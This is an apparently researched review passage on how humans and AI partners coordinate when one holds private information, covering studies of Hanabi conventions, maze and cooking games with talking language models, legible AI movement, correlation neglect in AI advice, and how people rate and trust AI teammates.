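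Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measure more directly whether players pass on information beyond the literal content of their hints. For each card played, they calculate the literal risk, which is the chance that the card will fail given only the hints and the visible cards. Suppose the hints show that a card is red or blue and numbered 2 to 5, and that the red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3. Eight unseen cards fit the description, and only three, a red 2 and two blue 4s, can go on a stack. The literal risk is 5/8, or 62.5%. The convention gap is the average literal risk minus the actual failure rate.

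The gap was 26.2 percentage points for pairs of people, 16.4 for people playing with AIs, and −0.6 for pairs of rule-based AIs. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) found a similar gap of 27.6 points in the human games that Dizdarević and colleagues had released. People can evidently infer a good deal from which hint a partner chose or when they gave it.

A positive gap shows that the partner's choices carried extra information, but not how much. It doesn't prove that the players shared a convention, because a partner who simply tends to point out playable cards also produces a positive gap. The figure for the AI pairs is hard to interpret too, because they mostly played cards that were certain to succeed. An agent that plays only such cards has a gap of zero, however informative its partner is.

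The comparison between AI partners is more useful. It shows that an informed AI's choice of what to mention, and when, can matter to people as much as the fact itself. In an earlier experiment with 228 people, the literal risk of the cards people played was about the same with all three AIs, between 38% and 41%. But people's plays failed 34% of the time with an AI that gave informative hints without considering what the person would do with them, and 14% of the time with one of the AIs that chose hints by reasoning about intentions. Two participants made more than half of the plays, but the contrast also held when Fukushima and colleagues compared each person's games with the different AIs.

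AIs can play well with people. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two AIs that had learned from human games outscored human experts when playing with a varied group of strangers. Each expert had played for more than 500 hours. The experts were still clearly better when they played with other experts. The groups were small, and the experts may not have played their best because they usually play with people they know.

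### A secret that everyone knows about

The kitchen benchmarks do not combine private information with real people. Zhang and colleagues tested people in kitchens where nothing about the task was hidden. The OvercookedV2 scores all come from pairs of AI agents, although the software has an interface for human players. Hanabi studies do include people, but each player knows something the other doesn't, and the rules give them a way to share it. None of these studies quite matches the case where an AI knows about a bonus and a person does not.

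Players in both games also know that they are missing information. A Hanabi player knows that their partner can see cards that they can't. In OvercookedV2, an agent that can't see the sign has learned from training on many games with both recipes that the right choice varies. An agent could therefore do very well in Demo Cook by relying on its partner to treat an onion in the pot as a clue, but a person unaware of a hidden bonus would not make that inference. A button that displayed the bonus would avoid this problem, because it would show the person that the bonus exists.

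The rewards also differ. In OvercookedV2, a cook who ignores the recipe scores zero on average, so agents have a strong incentive to learn to interpret their partners' behavior. In the hidden-bonus games, ordinary soups still earned points, so a person who never noticed the bonus would see a respectable score and have little reason to look for signals from the AI.

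## How much does it help if the partners can talk?

In the kitchen experiments so far, the cooks could signal only through their actions, and the agents in the bandit problems could send only three fixed kinds of message. Ordinary language is much less limited. Even a partner who has never imagined a bonus can understand "soups with only tomatoes pay double" without any prior agreement on what it means.

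### A maze with different walls

In *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication*, Chen, Fried and Topcu (2024) measured the effect of talking in a version of the board game *Gnomes at Night*. Two players take turns moving one piece through a 9-by-9 maze, and both receive the same reward when it reaches a treasure. Each player sees a different set of walls and can't move the piece through them, but can move it through walls that only the partner sees. In each round, only one player can see where the treasure is.

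The AI partner uses a language model, GPT-3.5, to turn each message from the human into one of nine flags. Five are moves (right, up, left, down and staying put), and the other four are accept, reject, inquiry and none. For example, "Can you move left by one step?" becomes left, and "I cannot, there is a wall in that direction" becomes reject.

A planner then chooses the AI's move by Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many simulated games, 100 per turn in this case. While it searches, it picks the move with the highest value of

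average reward + √2 × √(ln *N* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of simulations that have reached the current position and *n* is the number that tried this move. Suppose one move has averaged 0.6 over 40 tries and another 0.5 over 10. Their values are about 1.04 and 1.38, so the search tries the second move again, because it knows less about it. When the simulations end, the AI plays the move that it tried most often.

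The AI can't see the human's walls, so it starts by assuming the human can move in any direction from any square. If it asks the human to go right and the human rejects the request, it records that the human can't go right from that square and leaves the move out of later simulations. When the human requests a move that would run into one of the AI's walls, the AI tells the human. If the requested move is possible and ties for best, the AI plays it.

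Chen and colleagues recruited 150 people online to play five rounds with another person, with this talking AI, or with a mute AI that used the same planner. Teams with the talking AI needed fewer turns than teams with the mute AI in four of the five rounds, and took less time or about the same in four rounds. The overall difference in turns was significant, but the analysis counted each round separately even though the same people played all five. Pairs of people needed the fewest turns. They took longer than teams with the talking AI in four rounds, but both players had to type their messages.

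The exception was the fifth round, where a long wall cut off the treasure and human pairs did significantly better than people with either AI. Chen and colleagues suspect that this round needed a plan several moves long, which the flags can't express. For instance, one of their examples for GPT-3.5 turns "Right and then down" into just the flag for right, which leaves out the second move.

The AI also talked more than its partner, sending 18 messages a round to the human's nine, whereas players in human pairs each sent about seven. It recorded some walls on the human's side that did not exist. In a separate test on conversations between people, GPT-3.5 chose the right flag 74% of the time. A misread message can do lasting harm because the planner never removes a wall from its record.

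This result predates current language models, which would misread far fewer messages. But a better model would not fix the flags, because they would still reduce a whole route to its first step.

### Half a map each

*The Collaboration Gap* (November 2025) tests pairs of language models that can talk however they like. Each model gets a text map of the same 6-by-6 maze with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together show every square. The models must agree on each move before it counts, and they have up to 50 messages to reach the goal.

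The study separates the difficulty of the maze from the difficulty of talking about it. It first gave each of 32 models the full map, and half of them solved nearly every maze. It then gave a single model both half-maps, and about a third of the models did significantly worse. Finally, it split the half-maps between two copies of the same model. Almost every model did worse in a pair than it had alone, even though the pair had the same information.

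The table shows how some of these pairs did. "Progress" is the share of the shortest route that the pair had covered when it stopped or went wrong, so a pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

| Two copies of | Mazes solved | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 0.99 |
| Grok-3-mini | 82% | 0.90 |
| o3 | 66% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 0.48 |
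| GPT-4.1-mini | 1% | 0.39 |

GPT-5 had almost no gap, and its few failures came from the software that parsed its answers. Dividing a task between language models therefore doesn't necessarily reduce performance, and the models of late 2026 are stronger still. The weaker models' mistakes are useful because they show what partners need to accomplish by talking.

Many small models, including GPT-4.1-mini, never described their half of the map and instead asked about one square at a time as they moved. Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75 in progress, compared with 0.47 for those that didn't, but planning ahead helped only if the models had first shared their maps. These are correlations, and stronger models both shared maps and planned ahead more often.

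In other pairs, one partner misunderstood what the other shared. In one game between two copies of Grok-3, the first gave positions as row and column, but the second read them as column and row. The start and the goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order, so neither noticed the mix-up at first. Their conventions clashed like those in the kitchen, but here one sentence stating the order of the coordinates would have settled it.

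The first message often settled details such as which coordinates to use. When o3 opened a conversation with GPT-4.1-mini, the pair solved 52% of the mazes, but when GPT-4.1-mini opened, they solved 31%. Even when a second GPT-4.1-mini replaced o3 after the opening message, the pair did much better than two copies of GPT-4.1-mini on their own. o3's message set the coordinates and asked for the missing squares. It couldn't contain the solution, because o3 had seen only half the map. People usually send the first message to AI systems, so a vague request might hold back a capable partner in the same way, though the study didn't test this with people.

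The models also disagreed in about half of the conversations analysed, for example over whether a square was a wall. Disagreement can help if it leads the pair to check their maps. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected a move, Grok-3-mini went back over what each of them could see, and Gemini corrected itself. But Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes got stuck asking its partner to confirm a move they had already agreed on. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) finds that discussion helps less when agents keep their objections to themselves. In each round of the study, every agent writes down its real answer and a public one, which may differ.

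### Only one cook has the recipe

The mazes divide the information evenly, but in Sun, Zhang and colleagues' *Collab-Overcooked* (2025) only one of two cooks knows the recipe, so this test is closer to the case of a hidden bonus. One cook has the ingredients, chopping board and blender, the other has the pot, oven and serving area, and they can pass things only across a counter. The cook with the recipe has to tell the other what to fetch or prepare.

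Sun and colleagues tested ten language models on 30 dishes at six levels of difficulty, pairing each model with itself. The best, GPT-4o, finished 94% of the easiest tasks, 68% at the third level, 34% at the fourth and 4% at the hardest. Ten people who tried the tasks were close to perfect at every level.

The researchers scored requests and responses separately, counting a request as correct if carrying it out would bring the partner closer to a finished dish. Most of the larger models responded to requests better than they made them, so the main weakness was that the cook who needed help failed to ask for the right thing.

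Further tests suggest why. Models usually got the first request right and later ones wrong, even when the recipe spelled out every action. They handled a late step much better when the researchers moved it to the beginning, so they evidently knew how to ask for a chopped onion, for example, but lost track of when they needed it.

The benchmark has no condition in which both cooks know the recipe, so we can't tell how much of the failure comes from unequal knowledge. Cooking games can be hard even when knowledge is equal. In Jiao, Regmi and colleagues' *DUOCOOK* (2026), the much newer GPT-6 Astra controlled both cooks and completed only 35% of the orders, though it had to find everything in pictures.

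### Knowing what the partner lacks

An informed partner can volunteer a fact or wait for a question. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares these approaches in a game where two players sort objects into four bins. Each player holds some of the clues, such as "these two objects go in the same bin", without knowing which clues the other has. Sending a message uses up a turn.

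Pairs of language models that could only ask questions generally did better than pairs that could only volunteer clues. Questions named an object the player needed to place, while volunteered clues were often redundant or irrelevant. With the best version of the model, pairs that could both ask questions and volunteer clues did best.

Being able to ask questions helps the uninformed player only if they know what to ask. A player holding a toy bear knows that it belongs in some bin, so they can ask which one. A cook who doesn't know about a bonus has no reason to ask about it, so the AI has to bring it up.

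Peng and colleagues then had 30 people play 360 games with four versions of the AI, without telling them which version they had. People needed about as many steps with an AI that never spoke as with one that could both ask and tell, but they found the silent one more confusing. Talking probably saved few steps because there were only four bins, so guessing worked well. Some silent pairs of AIs solved more than 81% of their games by trial and error. Trial and error would help less with a hidden bonus, because ordinary soups still score.

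Groups of people also fail to share what they know. In a hidden-profile task, each group member has some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has, and only the combined facts point to the right answer. According to *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), a review of 65 studies found that these groups spent much more time on the facts everyone had than on the facts only one member had, and were far less likely to find the answer than groups whose members all had every fact.

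Language models have the same trouble. HiddenBench contains 65 tasks of this kind, mostly for four agents. *BASIS* (2026) explains that the agents decide alone, discuss, and then decide again. *Consilience* (2026) reports that the 15 models originally tested persistently failed to combine their facts, and that larger models were not reliably better. The earlier experiments with expert teams had a similar outcome, even when everyone knew who the expert was.

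Yet people did well in the maze and in the kitchen with one recipe, probably because those games make it obvious who knows what. A player who can see the treasure knows that the partner can't, whereas nobody in a hidden-profile task can tell which facts only they have. An AI that knows about a bonus may be in either position. If its instructions say that the human hasn't seen the bonus rule, its job is easy. If the rule is one line in a long description of the game, the AI may assume that the human has read it too.

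In *Sanzaru* (2026), agents differ in what they know, what they can perceive and how they can communicate, so each one has to reword a fact for each recipient and get it to the agent that can act on it.

### Knowing what matters

Even when it is clear who knows what, a speaker still has to choose what to say. VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, studied this choice with a building task. Three directors each see one side of a structure made of large Lego blocks, and a builder who sees none of these views follows one director's instruction at a time. Everyone can see what the builder has made so far. The table shows how much of the structure the team added in 20 turns, with GPT-4.1-mini in every role.

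| Who sees the plans | Share of the structure added |
|---|---|
| A builder working alone sees all three views and gets three suggested moves each turn | 62 points |
| Everyone sees all three views, but the directors give the instructions | 10 points |
| Each director sees one view | 6 points |

Most of the drop came before the researchers divided the information. Some of that earlier drop must be due to the lone builder's list of suggested moves, which the teams did not have. Still, turning a plan into instructions and choosing among them seems to have caused more of the drop than hiding the views did. Replacing the directors with the newer GPT-5.4-mini raised the last figure only to 8 points. Both models are small, so these results are little guide to how the best available models would do.

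The researchers define a fully useful instruction by two conditions. Everything it states must be true of what the speaker sees, and at least some of it must be new. The listener must also be able to recover what the speaker means, which they measure as

(facts in the message that the speaker knows) / (facts in the message, plus facts the speaker knows that the board doesn't yet show),

counting each fact once. The message is fully useful only if this equals 1. The standard is too strict for a builder who places one block at a time. If a director knows four facts that the board doesn't show and gives only the one that the builder needs next, the message scores 1/4.

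False instructions did the most harm, followed by irrelevant ones. Some directors kept giving orders about a wall that was already finished, and builders who followed them made more failed moves. Long messages did less harm, and putting two instructions in one message did almost none. A better listener can sort out cluttered messages, but that skill doesn't help with false ones because they contain no useful move to find.

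Noticing that a partner's message is wrong is a separate skill. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) tested it with the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*. One player sees a bomb covered in puzzles, and the other has the manual for defusing it but can't see the bomb. The manual's rules are arbitrary, so general knowledge doesn't help. The bomb explodes after three mistakes.

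In June 2026, none of the five leading model families that Parekh and colleagues tested defused even one beginner's bomb in real time, while nine of ten human pairs did. Speed was part of the problem because the clock kept running while the models wrote, but they still struggled with a single puzzle when the researchers paused it. The models overlooked implausible or ambiguous descriptions from their partners, lost track of what they had already done, and rarely recovered from a mistake.

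These failures may not carry over to games where the AI has to tell the human about a hidden bonus. Defusing a bomb takes a long exchange in which every detail matters, whereas the AI can describe a bonus in one sentence. The two tasks become more alike if the AI has many things it could mention and the human has time for only a few.

### Being believed

The human may hear about the bonus and still doubt it, as people doubted the robot that said it knew the best way to turn a table. In the earlier tomato example, the reward is 20 if both cooks choose onion, 40 if both choose tomato when the bonus is on, and 0 if they choose differently. Suppose the bonus is on and the informed cook says so. The other cook believes it with probability *b* and chooses tomato, or otherwise chooses onion.

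If the cooks can't talk again, the informed cook expects 40*b* from choosing tomato. This beats the 20 they would have earned in silence only if *b* is above one half. Choosing onion after the announcement wouldn't restore the 20 either, because the partner may already be on the way to the tomatoes. So an announcement that the partner probably won't believe can be worse than saying nothing.

A reply removes this risk. If the partner answers "OK, tomato" or "I'm sticking with onion", the informed cook can match the answer, and the pair earns 40*b* + 20(1 − *b*) = 20 + 20*b*, which is never less than 20. Conversation has this advantage over a one-way message even if the human doesn't trust the AI.

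People also find it easier to believe what they can check. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a chatbot. Each player earns more in a single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. One exchange of messages was enough to sustain cooperation, at a level no lower than with a human partner. Without messages, people often took advantage of a chatbot that had started by cooperating. The players could see in every round whether their partner had kept its word. A cook who can see the score could likewise test a claimed bonus for tomato soup by serving one.

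### When openness helps one side more

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues' *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) shows what disclosure can do when players' interests partly conflict. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a board of coloured squares and use up a chip of the matching colour for each step. Reaching the goal earns a player 20 points, and each chip left over earns 5. On some boards, Red can reach the goal with its own chips, while Blue needs at least one of Red's and scores 0 without it. Before they start, the players can sign a binding contract in which each promises the other some of the points for reaching the goal.

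GPT-4.1 played both sides, with each side instructed to look after its own score. When each player could see the other's position, goal, chips and best route, the contracts promised Red 12.9 points more than Red promised in return. When neither could see these things, Red's advantage was only 5.1 points. The extra information helped Red, who was already better placed. Blue still had reason to sign, since finishing is worth about 70 points to Blue, counting leftover chips.

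Wyse and colleagues think that Red bargained harder because it could see how much Blue needed help. Blue could also see that Red was able to walk away, which may have made Blue concede more. The experiment never let just one player see the other's state, so it can't separate these explanations or show whether Blue would gain by hiding only its own state. On boards where each needed the other, equal splits were somewhat rarer when both players could see each other's state, but the difference wasn't significant.

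In a purely cooperative game, Red would have no use for a better bargain, and both players could safely reveal everything. An AI assistant that negotiates with another person's assistant on its user's behalf is in a position closer to Blue's. It may have to withhold facts from the other assistant that it should volunteer to its own user.

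## Can people tell what their AI partner knows and intends?

An AI that can explain the bonus doesn't have to rely on its human partner to interpret its actions, but a silent one does. When the silent AI walks past the onions and picks up a tomato, the human has to work out that it is trying to make tomato soup and that it has a reason they can't see. A human who misses the goal will get in the way, and one who sees the goal but not the reason may dismiss the choice as a quirk.

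How much a tomato should tell the human depends on how reliable they think the AI is. Suppose they know that the bonus is on in 30% of games. If the AI picks the right ingredient 95% of the time, seeing it pick a tomato raises the probability of a bonus to

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89.

If the AI is right only 60% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.39. A human who mistakes this AI for the first, more accurate one will be far too sure of the bonus.

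### Guessing a goal from a few steps

In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) studied how people infer an AI's goal. In their example, two partners need both a hydrant and an extinguisher to put out a fire, and the human is closer to the hydrant. An AI that expects the human to take the nearest tool makes the long trip to the extinguisher. But if the human watches the AI and adjusts, the AI can head for the hydrant and leave the extinguisher to the human, which is faster.

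Their model of the human comes from level-k reasoning, a theory in economics about how far people think through what others will do. A level-0 player ignores everyone else. A level-1 player assumes that the others are level-0 and interprets their moves accordingly. If *g* is a possible goal and the partner has taken actions a₁ to aₜ in situations s₁ to sₜ, the level-1 player's belief in *g* is proportional to

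P(g) × π(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × π(aₜ | sₜ, g),

where P(g) is the belief before any moves and π is the probability that a level-0 player with that goal would make each move.

π is usually a player who always takes the shortest path, but Yu and colleagues learned it from games people played. They had 190 online workers play 30 games each on an 8-by-8 grid, where a worker and an AI each had to reach a star or a triangle and scored only if they chose the same shape without colliding. Although the researchers told the workers which shape to head for, the pair ended on the same shape in only 55% of games. A neural network trained on these games predicted 79% of new moves, compared with 45% for the shortest-path assumption.

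People were poor at reading goals. In one test, 200 workers watched recorded moves on a smaller grid and said which of two goals the player was pursuing. They were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The level-1 model with human-like moves matched their answers 58% of the time, and the version with shortest paths matched 50%. The human-like model is better, but it still predicts any one person's answer poorly.

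### An AI that is easier to read

Some moves reveal a goal much better than others. Suppose a cook is equally likely to want tomatoes or onions, and takes a direct step 50% of the time when heading for tomatoes and 40% of the time when heading for onions. Seeing two such steps raises the probability of tomatoes only to 0.61. Suppose the cook also takes a less common step 30% of the time for tomatoes and 5% of the time for onions. Seeing two of these raises the probability to 0.97. Researchers call behaviour legible when it separates the true goal from the alternatives. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) stresses that a legible movement is distinctive rather than efficient, and notes that most research on legibility concerns a single agent with one human observer, with little on teams.

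Yu and colleagues trained an AI to be legible by giving it extra reward when the belief model would infer its real goal from its moves. They showed 300 people recordings of four to eight moves by one of four AIs. People identified the goal 55% to 60% of the time when the AI took the shortest path or imitated human moves. When the AI had trained to be legible to someone who expects human-like moves, people identified the goal more than 70% of the time, but they still misread more than a quarter of the recordings.

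For the team game, the researchers trained a separate AI with a simulated partner that reads its moves and responds to them. The table compares this AI with two others in 10,000 simulated grids.

| Simulated human | AI trained with itself | AI trained with a human who ignores it | AI trained with a human who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI's apparent goal | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Infers the AI's goal and responds | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

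An AI that plans on its partner inferring its goal therefore loses points if the partner doesn't. To find out which row real people resemble, Yu and colleagues had 400 workers play 30 games each with one of these three AIs, an AI trained by fictitious co-play, or one trained by a similar method that also uses a varied group of partners. This time the workers had no instructions about which shape to choose. The AI that expected its partner to infer its goal scored significantly higher than all the others. A model that predicted the workers' moves was right 73% of the time when it accounted for their guesses about the AI's goal, and 61% when it assigned them a goal at random. People evidently respond to what the AI seems to be doing, even though they often misjudge it.

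How much this mattered depended on the grid. In one, the AI that expected people to infer its goal from its moves went up towards the star straight away, and 10 of 12 people went to the star too. The AI trained with itself moved down, which revealed nothing about its goal, and only 5 of 13 people ended up with the same shape as the AI. In another grid, most of the AIs waited until the human had shown a preference, and they performed similarly. Waiting works when either goal is acceptable, but it would fail if one soup carried a bonus the human didn't know about, because the human would show a preference for the wrong soup.

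The star and the triangle were also worth the same, so a worker who saw where the AI was heading could follow it without asking why. Someone who believes that tomato soup is worth less than onion soup, and sees the AI choose tomato, must also infer that the AI knows something they don't. These experiments did not test that inference.

An AI could also show its beliefs directly. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025), 279 people steered a worker to a station while an AI tried to infer which station they wanted and fetch the right tool. Some of them could see which station the AI currently thought they wanted. This improved how people perceived the collaboration but not how well the team performed. The human was the informed partner here, and seeing the AI's mistake may not have helped much if people could correct it only by walking somewhere else.

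### What people think the AI knows

People also form opinions of their AI partner's abilities. In *Human-AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Game Setting*, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020) had 164 people play a word-association game in which the partners held different information, and varied whether people believed they were playing with a person or an AI. Those who believed their partner was human rated their partner as more likeable, intelligent and creative, but this belief had no detectable effect on how often they won or how many turns they needed.

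*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, a related study by Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues, examined how people explained an AI's clues. In the game, Passcode, the AI knows a secret word and gives one-word hints, and the human guesses. The researchers first listened to 11 people think aloud as they played. The AI sometimes gave opposites as hints, which left one player puzzling over "chill" and "hectic". For "Paris", it offered "city", "usa" and "plant". Some players assumed that a strange hint must make sense and blamed themselves for not seeing how, while others immediately blamed the AI and were slow to consider that they had misunderstood it.

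In the online version, 89 people played five or ten rounds and then answered questions about the AI. It had no memory of earlier rounds and rarely changed its hints in response to wrong guesses. The less successful half of the players were significantly more likely to think that it remembered earlier rounds and adjusted its hints to their wrong guesses. This is the error in the tomato calculation, where the human reads too much into a move because they overrate their partner. Because the survey came after the games, it can't show whether overrating the AI made people lose. People who played ten rounds were no more accurate about the AI than those who played five.

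If people learn so little from ordinary play, they may need to test the AI on purpose. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) found that some people did this unprompted. When the right answer seemed obvious, they chose their role so that they could see how the AI handled the move before relying on it for harder ones. The paper recommends giving people chances to do this when little is at stake. These tests can show that an AI is competent, but not that it has private information, because the human already knows the answer.

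### Counting one clue twice

A person who rates the AI's ability correctly can still be wrong about whether it is telling them anything new. On 30 November 2026, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) publicised a study of this problem. According to its press release, which WebWire carried as *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, an assistant won't help, and can hurt, a person who doesn't realise it is repeating what they already know.

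*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, an earlier paper by the same group (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), gives an example of how large the mistake can be. One patient in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. Given the doctor's flag alone, the probability that a patient has the disease is 6.5%. If the AI also flags the patient, based on separate evidence, the probability rises to 83.1%. But if both flags are based on the same spot on the same X-ray, the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who takes the AI's flag for independent confirmation counts the same evidence twice and believes the probability is 83.1%.

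The mistake is called correlation neglect. The paper behind the press release, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, models it for yes-or-no questions. The person and the AI each hold some clues from a common pool. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Each side adds up its clues into a score, ℓ, which is positive if they favour yes and negative if they favour no. A person who neglects the overlap completely answers according to the sign of

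ℓ(human) + β × ℓ(AI),

where β is the weight they give the AI. It is 1 for someone who trusts the AI as much as its evidence deserves, and lower for someone who trusts it too little.

The formula shows why repeating clues can lower accuracy even when every clue is sound. Suppose a person has ten equally good clues and is right 76.0% of the time. An AI with three of the same clues gives its advice, and the person adds it in at full weight. Those three clues now count twice as much as the other seven, and accuracy falls to 74.8%. Accuracy is 76.6% if the AI instead has nine of the person's clues and one new one, and 84.1% if it has ten new clues.

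An AI can make this person less accurate only if the overlap exceeds 1 − β/2, where β is the person's trust in the AI, and the AI is sufficiently weaker than the person. At full trust, that means more than half of the AI's clues must be ones the person already has, and at half that trust, more than three quarters. Distrust therefore protects a person who double-counts, but it also wastes whatever is new in the advice. The harm is an exception to the rule that a person deciding alone can't lose by learning more, because that rule assumes they understand what they have learned.

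The press release overstates the danger when it says that, with high overlap and strong neglect, the team will do worse than either partner alone. In Kong and colleagues' model, a person who gives both sources some positive weight never does worse than the weaker of the two. When yes and no are equally likely beforehand, the formula also implies that complete double counting at full trust lowers accuracy by at most about 1.4 percentage points. Rare diseases and overtrust can make this loss larger.

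Kong and colleagues then applied the model to ChatBench, an existing experiment in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They used 2,199 answers from 315 workers who first answered alone, then saw an AI response from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b and answered again. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
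|---|---|---|
| Estimated overlap with the worker | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Worker with AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |

Neither AI came close to making people do worse. The workers gave the AI's evidence a little over a quarter of the weight it deserved, and at that level of trust, harm would be possible only if the overlap exceeded 0.86. The highest overlap, in mathematics, was about 0.20. The data also rule out the possibility that people ignored the overlap completely, though they don't show how much of it people noticed. The model predicts the harm in the headline, but these data don't show it.

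These workers mostly lost points by ignoring good advice. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they deferred to it 70% of the time. A simulated rule that weighed the worker's confidence against the AI's usual accuracy on the question deferred 92% of the time, which would have raised the team's accuracy to 87.7%. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. The rule used only those two numbers, while the workers could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning. So people can tell to some extent when a weaker AI is right, if they can see its reasoning.

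If only the AI knows about a bonus, a message stating it can't be double-counted, because it doesn't overlap with anything the human already knows. An action is riskier, because the AI may have several reasons for it. Suppose both cooks can see that the tomatoes are closer, and the AI would pick them 80% of the time even without a bonus. Seeing it pick a tomato should then raise the human's estimate of the probability of a bonus from 0.30 to only 0.34. A human who overlooks the shorter walk will arrive at 0.89, as in the first example, because they attribute the choice to the AI's private knowledge rather than to a distance they could both see. To signal the bonus clearly through its actions, the AI would need to choose tomatoes when the onions were closer.

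### Is an AI harder to read than a person?

Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (July 2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, argue that the differences between partners are larger and harder to interpret in human-AI teams than in human ones. An AI may differ greatly from a human colleague in speed, memory and sense of its own reliability. It also lacks the reputation, job title and accountability that help people make sense of a colleague's mistakes. This position paper grew out of a workshop with 70 researchers, and it cites other people's experiments but reports no new ones.

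The experiments here support parts of this. The Passcode players who assumed the AI had a memory would have been right about almost any human partner. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs played 50 rounds in which they took turns describing abstract figures for the other to pick out. Some people had a human partner and others had GPT-5. According to the paper's full title, people and language models both learn to form conventions, "just not with each other". Nobody was told which kind of partner they had, so a label can't explain the difference. The AI may still have been the one that failed to interpret its partner. In Fukushima and colleagues' Hanabi data, too, people inferred less from the unstated meaning of an AI's hints than from that of a person's.

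Other results suggest that AI behaviour is not inherently harder to read than human behaviour. If it were, Yu and colleagues' participants should have found the AI that imitated human moves easier to read than the one that took the shortest path, but they found the two about equally hard. Their legible AI was easier to read than either, and training a human colleague to move that way would be much harder. On a small grid with two possible goals, the difficulty seems to come from seeing only a few moves, whether a human or an AI makes them.

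There is little evidence on whether the differences are larger. GPT-4o had fewer clues in common with the ChatBench workers than the weaker Llama did, so the more capable AI also had more to tell people that they didn't already know. However, ChatBench had no human advisers, so we can't tell whether either AI differed from the workers more than another person would have.

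## How does unequal knowledge change trust and cooperation?

Someone can read an AI's move correctly and still not act on it. For example, a cook who sees the AI heading for the tomatoes and works out that it probably knows something has to decide whether to go along. That decision depends partly on trust, a word researchers use for several different things.

### Ratings, reliance and sacrifice

Many experiments measure trust by asking people after a game how far they agree with a statement such as "I do not trust the agent". Trust can also mean reliance, measured by whether people follow their partner when they would lose points if the partner were wrong. In economics, trust often means being willing to cooperate by giving up a personal gain in the hope that the partner will do the same.

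People can trust a partner and still become less willing to cooperate with it. In the merging-car experiment, drivers trusted the unpredictable car much less than the predictable one, yet they increasingly refused to yield to the predictable one.

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues) uses a common definition of trust: the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is well calibrated if it matches the agent's abilities. If the AI in a cooking game knows about a bonus that the person has never thought of, the person can hardly calibrate their trust in what it knows, because they are judging its cooking and don't realize that its knowledge matters too.

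Newer questionnaires measure more than trust. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents one scale for how cooperative a partner seems in a single session and another for the feeling of being a team. The first draws on qualities such as making one's intentions clear, knowing one's limits and responding to guidance. The second also covers what the person feels they contributed. In three studies with a total of 409 people, one of which used a cooperative card game, both scales distinguished better partners from worse ones. An informed AI that silently arranged for every soup to earn a bonus might raise the score but still do badly on both scales, because it would hide its reasons and could leave the human feeling unneeded.

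Reliance is harder to measure in a shared-score game than it looks. Suppose the AI picks a tomato in plain view in the earlier example. The human should copy it even if they are sure that the bonus is off, because two tomatoes still earn 10 points and a mismatch earns 0. Copying therefore reveals nothing about trust. A better test would have the AI recommend tomato and then let the human choose the ingredient for both cooks. If the human thinks the bonus is on with probability *r*, tomato is worth

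40*r* + 10(1 − *r*) = 10 + 30*r*,

and onion is worth 20, so a human who wants points and chooses tomato must put *r* above one third. The experimenter could then raise the value of onion soup step by step. Someone who still chooses tomato when onion soup is worth 31 must put *r* above 0.7.

The closest existing measure of trust is the literal risk that Fukushima and colleagues calculated for cards played in Hanabi. Someone who plays a card that looks risky from the hints alone is often relying on their partner to have meant more than they literally said. People took about the same risk with all three AIs, although their plays failed far more often with one than with another. Their reliance therefore seems to have depended little on how much each AI was telling them.

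### Good scores and poor ratings in Hanabi

Siu and colleagues ran a Hanabi experiment in 2021 to test whether people prefer the AI partner that plays best. Each of 29 adults played three games with a learned AI and three with a rule-based one, in varying order and without knowing which was which. The learned AI was trained with other-play, the method that discourages arbitrary codes, and at the time had the best published record with unfamiliar AI partners. The rule-based AI, SmartBot, was the strongest hand-written program when playing with itself. The researchers expected people to score higher with the learned AI and to like it more.

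Scores with the two partners did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but people preferred SmartBot on nearly all the subjective measures, which covered trust, teamwork, reliability and how well each side understood the other.

Players who scored higher tended to rate the team's play higher, but the correlation was only about 0.28, which accounts for roughly 8% of the variation. Their ratings of the AI's own play did not correlate significantly with the score. If the same holds in the kitchen, an AI that earns extra points from a hidden bonus may get little credit for them, even from a partner who notices that the total is high.

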